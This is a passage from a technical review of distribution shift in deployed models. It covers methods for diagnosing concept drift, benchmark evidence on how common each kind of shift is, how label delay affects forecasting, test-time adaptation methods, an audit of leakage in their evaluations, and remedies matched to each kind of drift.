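A small drop in a model's average accuracy can hide a much larger drop for a small group. Singh and colleagues give the example of a readmission model that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% accurate in another, where accuracy may have fallen by far more than two points for some patients. Their framework, SHIFT, tests for such hidden drops in two stages.

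The user first sets a minimum group size and a minimum rise in loss that would matter. The first stage tests whether covariate shift has raised the loss by more than that amount in any group above that size, and separately whether concept drift has. It uses one part of the data to find the group that seems worst affected and the rest to test whether the loss there has really risen. The data must be split this way because a search through thousands of possible groups will nearly always find one that looks bad by chance.

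If the first stage finds such a group, the second looks for a small set of variables that can account for the damage. It flags a set when the test fails to reject it as an explanation. The second stage therefore narrows down the possible explanations but doesn't prove any of them, since with few data the test rejects few sets and many are flagged.

In simulations with 8,000 cases from each period, SHIFT detected a concept drift confined to a small group in 56% of runs, against 26% and 6% for two general-purpose tests. It detected a covariate shift in 94% of runs, against 0% and 46%. These rates are rough because there were only 25 runs for each kind of drift, but SHIFT's advantage is clear.

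In one real case, a readmission model moved from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall and by 15.4 points in a group that made up 42% of the new patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits for both covariate shift and concept drift. The two hospitals had extracted this variable from their records differently, and once the researchers corrected the extraction, the covariate test was no longer significant. The faulty sensor on the chemical process is the same problem.

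In the other case, a model of public health insurance trained in Nebraska lost 13.7 points when used in Louisiana. SHIFT traced the loss to demographic variables. An update limited to those variables and the affected group reached an AUC (the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of 74.8%, compared with 73.0% for retraining on everything. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is only weak evidence for the narrower update.

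### Which features changed their relation to the outcome

Once an analyst knows that the mapping has changed, they may want to know which part of it changed. Comparing a model fitted to the old data with one fitted to the new can be unreliable, because the differences between them also reflect the errors of both models, and there are often too few new outcomes to fit the second model well.

Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, keep the old model and fit only a correction to it. Their method, SGShift, assumes that on a suitable scale

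new prediction = old prediction + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + …

SGShift chooses the coefficients δ to fit the new outcomes, with a penalty on the sum of their absolute values. A coefficient stays at zero unless changing it improves the fit by more than it increases the penalty. Suppose a lender's model gives the log-odds of default as 2 × debt − income, and the true relation becomes 3 × debt − income. The correction is 1 × debt + 0 × income, so SGShift has to find one number instead of learning the whole relation again, and it identifies debt as the feature whose role has changed. One variant adds artificial copies of the features, called knockoffs, which are constructed to carry no extra information about the outcome. If the method selects a real feature no more strongly than its copy, the selection was probably due to chance.

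Lyu and colleagues tested SGShift on three health datasets in which they had changed the role of a few known features. They scored each method by how well it ranked the changed features above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The knockoff variant scored between 0.86 and 0.99, and the best competing method between 0.76 and 0.83. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the knockoff variant found more than half of the changed features in one dataset with 100 new outcomes, and more than 85% with 500. The simulated changes acted on the same scale as SGShift's correction, which probably helped the method.

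On real data from before and after the Omicron variant of COVID-19, respiratory failure was the highest-ranked feature. Its link to hospital admission had weakened, which matches clinical reports that Omicron caused less severe lung disease.

However, a correction can restore accuracy even when there is no concept drift. In the earlier example, a straight line was fitted to y = x² on inputs between 0 and 1. When the inputs move to the range from 2 to 3, adding 4x − 6 makes the old line the best fit for the new range. SGShift would attribute the error to a change in the role of x, although the mapping is still y = x². One of its variants can absorb errors that the old model makes in both periods, but here the error differs between them.

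Lyu and colleagues tried to rule out this kind of explanation by reweighting the data. Correcting for covariate shift recovered at most 15% of the lost performance in their real cases, and correcting for label shift recovered less than 25% on average. They take this as evidence of concept drift, but they suspect the samples were too small for reweighting to work well, which weakens the inference.

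### Inputs that never occurred before

None of these methods can assess the mapping where old and new inputs do not overlap. Chen and Xia's measure, which compares the outputs for old inputs with those for nearby new ones, still gives a value there, but estimating it from samples raises two problems.

With many features, two samples of inputs from the same distribution lie far apart because the points are spread over such a large space. Chen and Xia correct for this by splitting each sample into halves, measuring the distance between the halves, and subtracting it from the distance between the old and new samples. In their simulations with 70 features, the corrected distance stayed close to the true value, while the uncorrected one was far too high.

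The second problem is noise in the outputs, which the estimator does not correct for. Suppose the mapping has not changed and outputs vary around it with a standard deviation of 5. Two outputs for the same input then differ by about 5.6 on average, so the estimated concept drift is about 5.6 when the true drift is zero. Chen and Xia prove that this error cannot exceed the sum of the two periods' noise levels, which is 10 in this case. One could compare the estimate with the same quantity computed between two halves of the old data, where noise should have roughly the same effect.

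Chen and Xia trained a network on 60 enzyme families to predict the temperature at which an enzyme changes state, then applied it to 120 other families. Thousands of entrants in a public competition had failed at this task. The estimated error bound was close to the actual error for most families, and the changed mapping accounted for much of the bound. Chen and Xia conclude that concept drift made the competition so hard. That may be true, but their measure of concept drift also grows when the same rule applies to distant inputs, as it did for the growing town, and when the measurements are noisy. On a benchmark of photographs, cartoons and other picture styles, the bound was much looser, though it still rose and fell with the error.

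### How common is each kind of drift?

The best-known count comes from *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which used tables of data about people and traffic. The paper applied the method of Cai and colleagues to 169 pairs of old and new settings in which a model lost more than 8 points of accuracy. In 87% of the pairs, a change in the mapping from inputs to outcomes accounted for more than half of the loss, though the paper's introduction gives the share as 80%. The table shows seven of the paper's settings. The last column shows how closely accuracy in the new setting followed accuracy in the old one across thousands of model configurations, where 1 is a perfect straight line.

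| Task | From → to | Points lost | Share due to changed mapping | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving home | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
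| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income (constructed) | mostly young → mostly older | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The models that did best before the shift also tended to do best after it where covariate shift dominated, but the old ranking was a poor guide where the mapping from inputs to outputs had changed. Someone with several candidate models can therefore treat a changed ranking as a rough extra sign of concept drift, although seven settings are too few to set a threshold.

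Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the main reason for the changed mappings. The California model lost 10.3 points in Puerto Rico, but only 2.1 when its inputs also included how well each person speaks English. In image recognition, by contrast, the picture contains nearly everything a person needs to label it, so *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) predicts that covariate shift will dominate there.

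The count is less alarming for a model that stays in one place. It includes only shifts that greatly reduced performance, so it does not measure how often mappings change. Nearly all of the pairs also compare different places. The one setting that followed the same population over time had mostly covariate shift.

A second benchmark had different results. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) tested 19 methods on 15 tasks from medicine, finance, education and public policy. Accuracy fell more on tasks where the proportions of the outcomes changed more (a correlation of 0.7), but the loss had no clear relation to the paper's measures of covariate shift or concept drift. The four tasks with the largest changes in proportions also had the largest losses, from 11 to 34 points.

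The two results conflict less than they seem to. Label shift usually changes P(y|x) as well, so part of what Gardner and colleagues count as label shift would appear as a changed mapping under Cai and colleagues' method. Gardner and colleagues also compared shift sizes across 15 tasks, a much cruder method than splitting the loss within each task, and they describe this part of their analysis as exploratory. Liu and colleagues therefore provide stronger evidence about the cause. Neither benchmark covers forecasting.

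The kind of drift affects which model to choose. In *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) found that TabPFN v2, a network pre-trained on synthetic tables, suits small datasets with covariate shift but performs substantially worse under concept drift.

### How long the outcomes take

Every method that can identify a changed mapping needs new outcomes, and some outcomes take much longer to arrive than others. The operator of a load forecaster can check the first hour of a forecast after an hour and a whole day's forecast after a day. In the TableShift tasks, a hospital must wait six hours to know whether a patient has developed sepsis within the predicted window, and 30 days to know about a readmission. In consumer credit, Solozobov reports a wait of 12 to 36 months.

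The number of outcomes matters as well as the delay. Suppose the losses of groups A and B are error rates, and group B's has risen from 20% to 40%. With 100 new cases in B, the standard error of the new rate is about 5 points, so the rise is easy to detect. Since B makes up 60% of cases, this takes about 167 new cases in all. A large hospital may see that many patients in a few days, but collecting them would take five and a half months for a model that makes one forecast a day, even if each outcome arrives promptly. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% with the same certainty would take about 6,900 cases in B.

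Outcomes that arrive early can also be misleading. Suppose a hospital discharges 100 patients on one day, and 15 of them will return within 30 days, 5 in the first ten. On the tenth day, the only settled outcomes are the 5 readmissions, since any of the other 95 patients could still come back. An error monitor that used only settled outcomes would calculate a readmission rate of 100% and flag a drastic change in the mapping. Waiting until the whole group has passed the 30 days avoids this error. For loans, the same kind of wait means that a diagnosis made today may describe the mapping for borrowers who applied three years ago.

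## How do deployed models relearn a changed mapping?

A model can learn that a 50-megawatt morning now precedes a 35-megawatt afternoon only from days on which this has happened. The outcomes that reveal a changed mapping are therefore also needed to relearn it. Label-free updates of normalisation layers, like those Wu and colleagues tried on share prices, do not use these outcomes. Forecasting has an advantage over most tasks because every label arrives without anyone having to collect it, but the labels arrive late.

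### When a label becomes usable

A forecast made at step s covers steps s + 1 to s + H, so its full label is known only at step s + H. A model that issues a 24-hour forecast every hour always has 24 forecasts with incomplete labels. After a sudden change in the mapping, the first forecast whose whole horizon falls after the change takes H steps to get a full label. With hourly data and a horizon of 720 steps, the model has no complete example of the new behaviour for 30 days.

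Real systems add further delay, because someone has to collect, verify and process the readings. In *Training on the Future*, Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026) write d for the total wait between making a forecast and using its label. d must be at least H, because the label doesn't exist before then.

Several methods update sooner by using partial labels, meaning the part of the horizon that has already been observed.

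### Retraining and gradient steps

The most direct response to a changed mapping is to retrain the whole model on data that include the new period. In the solar town, suppose the data cover 1,000 days without panels and 100 days with them, and the mornings are alike in both periods. A model retrained on all the data forecasts the average outcome for a 50-megawatt morning, which is 57.7, when the correct forecast is now 35. Retraining on only the last 100 days gives 35, but this requires knowing when the panels arrived, and it discards 1,000 days that are still useful for learning everything else.

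Retraining also takes time and computation. Im and Kwon (2026), in *COSA*, list catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier, as another drawback of updating a model's own parameters on a stream. D3A, a 2024 method, updates less often by waiting for evidence of drift. It monitors the z-score of the model's losses, which is the distance of a loss from the usual mean in standard deviations. If losses have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, a loss of 8 has a z-score of 4. When D3A detects drift, it updates all the parameters on a large store of accumulated data, with random noise added to narrow the gap between old and new data.

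Online gradient descent goes to the other extreme and updates after every new label:

θ ← θ − η · ∂(ŷ − y)²/∂θ

Here θ is a parameter and η is the learning rate, which scales each step. Suppose the town's model multiplies the morning load by θ = 1.2. On the first day with panels, the morning load is 50, so the model forecasts 60, but the true value is 35. The gradient of the squared error is 2 × 25 × 50 = 2,500. With η = 0.0001, θ falls to 0.95 and the forecast for the same morning falls to 47.5.

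Each step multiplies the error on its own example by 1 − 2ηx², which here is 0.5. With η = 0.0003, the factor at 50 megawatts is −0.5, so the forecast overshoots but still converges. At 80 megawatts, the same learning rate gives a factor of −2.84, and the error nearly triples in size with every step. A learning rate that converges at one input level can therefore diverge at another.

Delayed feedback makes this worse. Suppose the last step of a 24-hour forecast, issued every hour, suddenly becomes 25 megawatts too high. An offset added to the forecast should settle at −25. If each update removes half of the latest known error, immediate feedback moves the offset to −12.5, then −18.75, then −21.9. With a delay of 24 hours, the first 24 errors to arrive all come from forecasts made before any correction. Each one lowers the offset by 12.5, taking it to −300.

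A much smaller learning rate avoids the overshoot but slows learning. Another remedy is to recompute each old forecast with the current parameters before measuring its error, so the model does not correct the same mistake 24 times.

### Small adapters around a frozen model

Most recent methods leave the forecaster frozen and train only an adapter. The first designed for forecasting was TAFAS, which Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Battling the Non-stationarity in Time Series Forecasting via Test-time Adaptation*, introduced (a different team from RevIN's). It puts one module before the forecaster and another after it. For each variable, the module computes

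x̃ = x + tanh(α) · (Wx + b)

where x is the look-back window or, in the second module, the forecast. The matrix W and the vector b define a correction, and the gate tanh(α), which lies between −1 and 1, controls how much of it to apply. W and b start at zero, so at first the adapter changes nothing.

An adapter of this kind can correct a change that normalisation cannot. In the series whose coefficient changed from 0.5 to −0.5, with c = 0, the frozen model's forecasts have the right size but the wrong sign. If training brings tanh(α) · W to −2 in the output module, each forecast ŷ becomes ŷ − 2ŷ = −ŷ, which is correct. But if two different mornings both lead to a forecast of 60, an output module on its own corrects them in the same way, even if the panels affect only one of them.

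TAFAS finds the strongest cycle in the look-back window, such as 24 hours, and waits for one cycle of new values. It then updates the modules using the true values received so far for the earliest forecast in the current group, and all the true values for the latest group whose outcomes are fully known. Finally, it recomputes the current forecasts and replaces the parts whose true values are still unknown. Kim and colleagues report that TAFAS cut the MSE of iTransformer, a transformer forecaster, from 0.786 to 0.704 on ETTh1 at 720 steps, and from 0.241 to 0.239 on ETTh2 at 96 steps.

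Three later methods vary this design:

- PETSA, from Medeiros, Sharifi-Noghabi and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate Parameter-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting*, replaces W with a product of two thin matrices, which needs far fewer parameters. Its loss is less sensitive to outliers and also compares the cycles and local shapes of forecast and truth. It had the lower error more often than TAFAS (127 wins against 88), but many of the differences are in the third decimal place.
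- COSA keeps only an output module. Its correction also depends on the averages of the last ten batches of observed values, so the same forecast can get different corrections at different recent levels. Im and Kwon report an MSE 14% to 17% lower than without adaptation.
- DynaTTA changes the speed of adaptation. According to *Shift-Aware Test Time Adaptation and Benchmarking for Time-Series Forecasting*, it estimates the size of the shift from prediction errors and from changes in the model's internal features. *RG-TTA* (2026) gives the details: the z-score of the error and two distances between current and stored features determine the learning rate.

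*The Forecast After the Forecast* (2026) takes the same approach and explicitly limits how far each module can move the input or the forecast.

### Correcting the model's features

Huang and colleagues call normalisation ineffective against concept drift. They argue that drift usually comes from hidden factors such as the state of the economy, so they correct the features inside the network, where such factors should be represented. Their method, ADAPT-Z, divides the model into an encoder, which turns the input window into features z, and a prediction head g. It then looks for a correction δ that brings g(z + δ) close to the true value.

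The simplest version learns one δ by delayed gradient descent:

δ(t+1) = δ(t) − η · ∂(g(z(t−k) + δ(t−k)) − y(t−k))²/∂δ(t−k)

where k is the number of steps ahead. This helped a little, but the gradients are k steps old and the best correction may depend on current conditions. ADAPT-Z therefore uses a small network that computes δ from the current features and the gradients of recent matured errors. The network itself keeps learning from labels as they mature, along with the model's last layer.

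In tests with three forecasters and horizons of 12, 24 and 48 steps, ADAPT-Z lowered the average MSE on all 13 datasets, by 0.98% (exchange rates) to 12.61% (solar power). Ten of the reductions were below 6%. Huang and colleagues trained on 60% of each series. They criticise the common split of 25% for training and 70% for testing because, on the ETT data, it implies almost two years of deployment without retraining.

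One variant trained for three extra epochs on the training data, then kept every parameter frozen during deployment. On PEMS04, a road-traffic dataset, it cut iTransformer's MSE from 0.140 to 0.120, and continuing to update the parameters during deployment barely reduced the error further. This does not contradict the lower bound for frozen models, because the variant also takes past gradients as input, and these carry the errors of earlier forecasts whose true values are now known. Part of the gain may come from the extra epochs, which also fine-tuned the forecaster.

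### Training on the future

Historical data contains every true value from the start, so an update during evaluation can use labels that would not yet exist in deployment. This error, called leakage, occurs in many online-forecasting experiments, which update the model at step s + 1 on the full label of the forecast made at step s. With a 24-step horizon, 23 of that label's 24 values are still in the future, and the next forecast has to predict all 23.

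Grouping forecasts into batches can hide the fact that a model has trained on values it is then tested on predicting. Suppose the horizon is 96 steps and each batch contains 48 successive forecasts. The labels of the first batch cover steps 1 to 143, and the first forecast of the second batch covers steps 49 to 144. A model that trains on the whole first batch before making that forecast has already trained on 95 of the 96 values it must predict.

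In May 2026, Wang, Xu and colleagues made this objection to COSA's formulas in *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* and proposed using only matured labels. Im and Kwon describe COSA's procedure as free of leakage. Fentazi and colleagues, who worked inside the released code, accept that description, so the formulas and the code may differ. Wang and colleagues left out exchange rates at 720 steps because no batch matures before the test data end, yet Im and Kwon report that COSA cut iTransformer's MSE there from 0.854 to 0.342. This result remains puzzling because matured labels can have contributed little to it.

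Wang and colleagues also question the benefit of adapting to partial labels, although this involves no leakage. By the time the first 24 values of a forecast are known, they are also in the look-back window of the newest forecast, so the frozen model can use them without any training. In the researchers' comparison over the same future steps, TAFAS's adjusted first forecast was generally worse than the unadjusted last forecast of the batch, and often no better than unadjusted forecasts from the middle.

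TAFAS lost little accuracy without any partial labels. On ETTh1, the original version had the lower error in 13 of 20 settings, but the gap exceeded 1% in only two, both at 720 steps. The adapters still usually beat the frozen model. With DLinear on exchange rates at 336 steps, the MSE was 0.328 for the frozen model, 0.305 with TAFAS and 0.299 with FAC, the paper's own adapter, which adjusts each frequency of the input and the forecast separately.

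The strict version delays learning because it uses a batch only once the labels for all its forecasts are complete. With 97 forecasts in a batch and a horizon of 96 steps, the first forecast's label is complete after 96 steps but is not used until step 192.

### Recursive least squares

Gradient descent needs a learning rate. Recursive least squares, a textbook method from signal processing, does not. It maintains the weights that best fit all the examples so far, with older examples counting for less. Let x be a vector of features, y the true value and w the weights, so that the prediction is wᵀx. For each matured example, the method computes

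g = Px / (λ + xᵀPx)

w ← w + g · (y − wᵀx)

P ← (P − g xᵀP) / λ

The matrix P measures how uncertain the weights still are, and the gain g turns the latest error into a change of weights. The forgetting factor λ is at most 1, and an example n steps old counts λⁿ times as much as the newest, so the method's memory is roughly 1/(1 − λ) examples.

In an example with one feature, x is the frozen forecast of 60, w = 1, P = 0.0001, λ = 0.99, and the true value is 35. Then g = 0.006/1.35 = 0.0044, and w becomes 1 − 0.0044 × 25 = 0.89, which corrects the same forecast to 53.3. The step removes a share Px²/(λ + Px²) of the error, here 27%. This share is always between 0 and 1, so a step cannot overshoot its own example, however large x is. The update also computes the error with the current weights, which avoids the repeated correction that delay causes in simple gradient descent.

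Forgetting can also make P too large. If x stays near zero, as solar output does at night, the subtraction in the last formula does almost nothing, but P still grows by a factor of 1/λ per step. With λ = 0.99, P is about 150 times larger after 500 such steps, so the next ordinary example almost entirely determines the weights. Capping P prevents this.

### How fast to forget

The forgetting factor λ determines how many new examples it takes to replace an old mapping. In the series whose coefficient reversed, suppose the only feature is the old forecast, so the correct weight changes from 1 to −1. After n matured examples of the new behaviour, the weight is about 2λⁿ − 1 and the excess error is about 1.33 · λ²ⁿ. Noise permanently adds about (1 − λ)/(1 + λ) times the noise variance to the error, and the noise variance here is 1.

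| λ | Memory (examples) | Excess error after 24 new examples | After 240 | Permanent cost of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.053 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1.27 | 0.82 | 0.0005 |

Fast forgetting seems to add little error in this example, but the noise is independent and well behaved, and there is only one weight to learn. Each extra weight adds its own error from noise. Successive 24-hour forecasts also share most of their unforeseen events, so 100 hourly errors may provide only as much information as a handful of independent ones.

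Faulty readings do more damage when a model adapts from only a few examples. *STEPS* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a method that extends the errors at the start of a forecast smoothly over the remaining steps, up to a fixed limit. Without the limit, the method was slightly more accurate on clean data, but its accuracy fell faster when outliers replaced some of the observed values.

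Label delay limits how well a model can track a changing mapping, whatever its forgetting factor. Suppose the coefficient flips between 0.5 and −0.5 every 24 steps and labels take 24 steps to mature. A method that learns perfectly from the latest labels always applies the previous regime's correction, so its excess error stays at 1.33. The frozen model has the correct coefficient half the time, so its excess error averages 0.67.

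### An audit with honest delays

In October 2026, Fentazi and colleagues tested TAFAS, PETSA, COSA and DynaTTA with strictly delayed labels. They patched each method's released code so that a forecast's full label became usable only one, two or four horizons after the forecast. The methods could still use partial labels, but these arrived with the same extra lag. The forecaster was PatchTST, with a look-back window of 96 steps and a horizon of 24, trained with the recipe in COSA's code and then frozen. For each of five datasets, they trained on the first 25% of the series and ran the methods on the last 70%. They checked whether differences could be due to chance by repeatedly resampling two-day stretches of the errors.

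They also ran two correctors that take little compute and get their weights from formulas instead of gradient steps. The first is their own bank of recursive least-squares filters. Each filter corrects the forecast for one variable at one step of the horizon, using the frozen forecast, a constant, the latest reading and the reading one day earlier, with both readings measured relative to the past day's mean. The bank produces a corrected forecast for each of six forgetting factors, then takes the median of those six and the uncorrected forecast. The second corrector follows ELF, an earlier method. It fits a new linear forecaster to the raw look-back windows as labels become available and blends it with the frozen one, giving more weight to whichever has had smaller recent errors.

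The table shows the MSE at the shortest honest delay:

| Method | ETTm1 | ETTh2 | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the latest value | 1.801 | 1.120 | 1.043 | 71.84 | 2.574 |
| Repeat the value from a day earlier | 0.963 | 1.484 | 1.768 | 6.456 | 0.783 |
| Frozen PatchTST | 1.524 | 1.373 | 0.655 | 4.755 | 0.413 |
| TAFAS | 1.403 | 1.386 | 0.656 | 4.807 | 0.412 |
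| PETSA | 1.502 | 1.441 | 0.787 | 6.622 | 0.460 |
| COSA | 1.024 | 1.734 | 0.648 | 5.525 | 0.412 |
| DynaTTA | 0.617 | 1.488 | 0.697 | 5.456 | not run |
| ELF-style corrector | 0.562 | 1.065 | 0.610 | not run | not run |
| Least-squares bank | 0.661 | 1.508 | 0.624 | 4.758 | 0.410 |

On ETTm1, all four published methods improved on the frozen model, although PETSA's gain was significant in only one of three training runs. The bank beat three of them by wide margins, but DynaTTA beat the bank by 7%. DynaTTA used about 2,500 times as much computation per update as the bank, and its lead disappeared at longer delays. The ELF-style corrector beat all four published methods.

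On the other four datasets, the largest significant gain by any published method over its own frozen model was TAFAS's 0.5% on Traffic, which became a loss when labels arrived later. Losses were much larger, with PETSA raising the error by 20% on Weather, 39% on Electricity and 11% on Traffic, and COSA and DynaTTA raising it by about 15% on Electricity. On ETTh2, with labels delayed by four horizons, COSA's MSE was 2.13 against 1.37 for the frozen model. The bank was also significantly worse than the frozen model there, at 1.75, which Fentazi and colleagues report as a failure of their own method.

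Leakage made simple adapters look more accurate than they were. One of them adds a running average of past errors to the forecast. On ETTh2, with updates after one step, its MSE was 0.63 with PatchTST and 0.78 with DLinear. With delays that prevented leakage, these rose to 1.32 and 1.42, increases of 110% and 83%. The abstract describes this as inflating the apparent gains by up to 110%, but the percentages refer to the error. The frozen DLinear model scored 1.29, so the adapter appeared to reduce its error by 39% but actually increased it by 10%. The audit did not run the four published methods with leaky updates, so it does not show how much leakage affected their original results.

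It is less clear that the gains on ETTm1 come from relearning a changed mapping. The frozen PatchTST did worse there than repeating yesterday's value, so there was plenty to gain from fixing a weak model. The forgetting factors offer a test. The table gives the MSE of single least-squares filters on top of DLinear:

| Forgetting factor | ETTm1, leaky updates | ETTm1, honest delay | ETTh2, honest delay | Weather, honest delay |
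|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (never forgets) | 0.581 | 0.585 | 1.231 | 0.658 |
| 0.9999 | 0.569 | 0.575 | 1.220 | 0.650 |
| 0.9995 | 0.544 | 0.561 | 1.186 | 0.821 |
| 0.999 | 0.528 | 0.559 | 1.167 | 1.238 |
| 0.995 | 0.470 | 0.609 | 1.504 | 5.736 |
| 0.99 | 0.421 | 0.708 | 4.251 | 12.507 |
| Frozen model | 1.534 | 1.534 | 1.289 | 1.412 |

On ETTm1, the filter that never forgets achieves 97% of the best filter's gain under realistic delays, so continual change during deployment explains very little of the improvement. Because the filter learns only from the deployment period, the remaining improvement could come from a single change after training or from a poorly trained model. The training recipe changed PatchTST's frozen MSE on Electricity from 119.6 under the auditors' own recipe to 4.76 under the recipe in COSA's code, a larger difference than any effect of adaptation in the study.

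The table also shows that leakage makes fast forgetting look better than it is. With leaky updates on ETTm1, faster forgetting is always better, because the newest label is the value right next to the one the filter must predict. When updates use labels only once they are available, the error is lowest with a memory of about 1,000 steps. On Weather, a memory of 100 steps gives an MSE nine times that of the frozen model. As the delay grew, the best memory got longer and the best learning rate for gradient methods got smaller. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) likewise treats the balance between tracking change and avoiding unstable updates as the main difficulty for such methods.

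Choosing the forgetting factor automatically turned out to be hard. Fentazi and colleagues tried always using the filter with the lowest matured loss so far. This gave an MSE of 2.75 on ETTh2 and 10.52 on Weather, compared with 1.17 and 0.80 for the median, because a filter's failure doesn't show up in the matured loss until d steps after it starts. Choosing a filter this way beat the median only on Electricity, by 10%, where the fastest forgetting was best throughout.

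The audit's main weakness is its short horizon of 24 steps, because the largest gains reported for the published methods are at horizons of several hundred steps. *DBCM* (2026), which introduces a competing adapter, reports average error reductions over 144 settings of 4.07% for TAFAS and 2.61% for PETSA, with TAFAS's gain growing from 2.83% at 96 steps to 5.46% at 720. *Correction-space Cross-variate Interaction for Test-time Adaptation in Time Series Forecasting* (Deng, Pechenizkiy and Deng, 2026) reports an average reduction of 25.82% for an adapter built on COSA that shares corrections between variables and updates only after the horizon has passed. Neither paper includes the low-compute correctors, so nobody yet knows whether they would do as well at long horizons.

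The audit's evidence for a safeguard is stronger. On ETTh2, with feedback delayed by four horizons, the ELF-style corrector's MSE was 1.33, statistically the same as the frozen model's 1.37, while most of the other methods were significantly worse. Its weights depend on late feedback, like the choice of a single filter, but they blend the new forecaster with the frozen one instead of switching between them. As the new forecaster's errors grew, the blend moved back towards the frozen model.

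## Which adaptation suits which kind of drift?

A remedy for drift helps only if the information it uses, such as the window's own mean or the latest outcomes, reflects what has changed. The table lists the remedy to try first for each diagnosis.

| Diagnosis | Remedy to try first | Why it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs have moved or stretched, and the outputs move with them | Instance normalisation, reversed on the output | The window itself gives the new level and scale, so no outcomes are needed |
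| The inputs have changed in another way, and the mapping has not | Reweighting the old examples, or training on more varied ones | The old outcomes are still right, but too few of them come from cases like the new ones |
| Label shift | Re-estimating the class proportions and adjusting the predicted probabilities | Each class looks as it did before, so the proportions are the only unknown |
| The mapping has changed, and outcomes arrive quickly | An online corrector around the frozen model | Recent outcomes reveal the new mapping, and a small correction needs few of them |
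| The mapping has changed, and outcomes arrive slowly | Retraining on recent data once it exists, with fallback rules and human review until then | Nothing yet available reveals the new mapping, so the aim is to limit the damage |
| The mapping depends on an unrecorded variable | Recording that variable and adding it to the inputs | The mapping given that variable may never have changed, so the old data stay useful |

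### When the mapping has not changed

Instance normalisation suits the growing town but fails for the car park. Fu and Yang tried to choose a normaliser from the properties of the data and picked the wrong one, so it is safer to compare the candidates, including no instance normalisation, on the most recent outcomes.

For other input changes, the choice between reweighting and collecting new data depends on whether the training data contain any cases like the new ones. Cai and colleagues tested both remedies on their employment model. Reweighting worked well when the training data contained some people over 25. When they contained none, there were no such people to reweight, but fitting a new model on people of all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%.

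Under label shift, one can estimate the new class proportions without any new labels. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, do this with the confusion matrix C, which records how often the classifier predicts each class for true members of each class. One measures C on old labelled data. If r holds the shares of the predicted classes among the new cases and q the unknown true shares, then r = Cq, so, as *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) writes it,

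q = C⁻¹ r

In the property-news example, suppose a classifier predicts "dwelling house" whenever an article contains the word "garden", which appears in 60% of articles on dwelling houses and 30% of those on holiday homes. If it now predicts "dwelling house" for 54% of all articles, the share q of dwelling houses satisfies 0.6q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.54, so q = 0.8. The predicted probabilities can then be corrected by multiplying each one by the ratio of its class's new share to its old share and rescaling them to sum to 1. For an article containing "garden", this raises the probability of "dwelling house" from 0.67 to 0.89, the correct value under label shift.

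The method works even though this classifier is poor, because Lipton and colleagues require only that C can be inverted, so that different proportions produce different predictions. But a poor classifier magnifies noise, and here an error of one point in the 54% becomes an error of 3.3 points in q. The main alternative finds the proportions by maximum likelihood. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), it needs a fully calibrated classifier, one whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time.

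Neither method can test whether label shift has occurred. If covariate shift had raised the share of articles with the word to 54%, the true share of dwelling houses would be 53%, but the formula would still return 80%. Labelling about 50 new articles would show which explanation is right, because the two predicted shares are 27 points apart and the standard error of the observed share would be only 6 or 7 points.

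### When the mapping has changed

If outcomes arrive within hours or days, a small corrector can learn from them. In the audit by Fentazi and colleagues, simple correctors often did as well as elaborate ones, and the most dependable safeguard was to blend the corrector with the frozen model, using weights based on their recent errors.

A lender that waits 24 months for outcomes cannot use recent ones to update its model. Meanwhile, it can limit the loss from each mistake, for example by capping the size of loans to applicants near the approval threshold. It can also send those applicants to a human reviewer, who may know that a large local employer has just closed. Reviewers have no outcomes either, so their judgement is a stopgap. An earlier substitute for the outcome, such as a missed payment in the first three months, shortens the wait, provided its relation to default has not also changed.

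Sometimes the mapping changes only because a variable is missing from the inputs. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, classify drift by its cause and call this case confounder drift. Their example is a hospital where severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. Suppose 40% of severely ill patients and 90% of mildly ill patients recover after treatment. If half of the treated patients are severely ill, 65% recover. If that share rises to 80%, only 50% recover, although the treatment still works equally well for each group as before.

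A model whose only input is the treatment suffers concept drift when the severity of cases changes. Retraining corrects its prediction from 65% to 50%, but only until the severity changes again. A model that also takes severity as an input needs no retraining. Cai and colleagues point out that collecting an extra feature can cost less than labelling enough new data to fit a new model.

When a variable can't be recorded, something related to it may be an adequate substitute. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* uses a language model to convert each row of a table into features, which also lets the input include written information about where the data come from. Small neural networks using these features beat every method that used the ordinary columns in 85% of the settings for predicting income and 78% of those for predicting who moves home.

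### Learning only what stays the same

Invariant learning takes a different approach and tries to make retraining unnecessary. It divides the training data into environments, such as hospitals or years, and looks for relations that hold in all of them. Three well-known versions differ in what they minimise:

- GroupDRO minimises the loss in the worst environment.
- VREx minimises the total loss plus a penalty on how much the loss varies between environments.
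- IRM looks for features on which a single final classifier is the best one in every environment.

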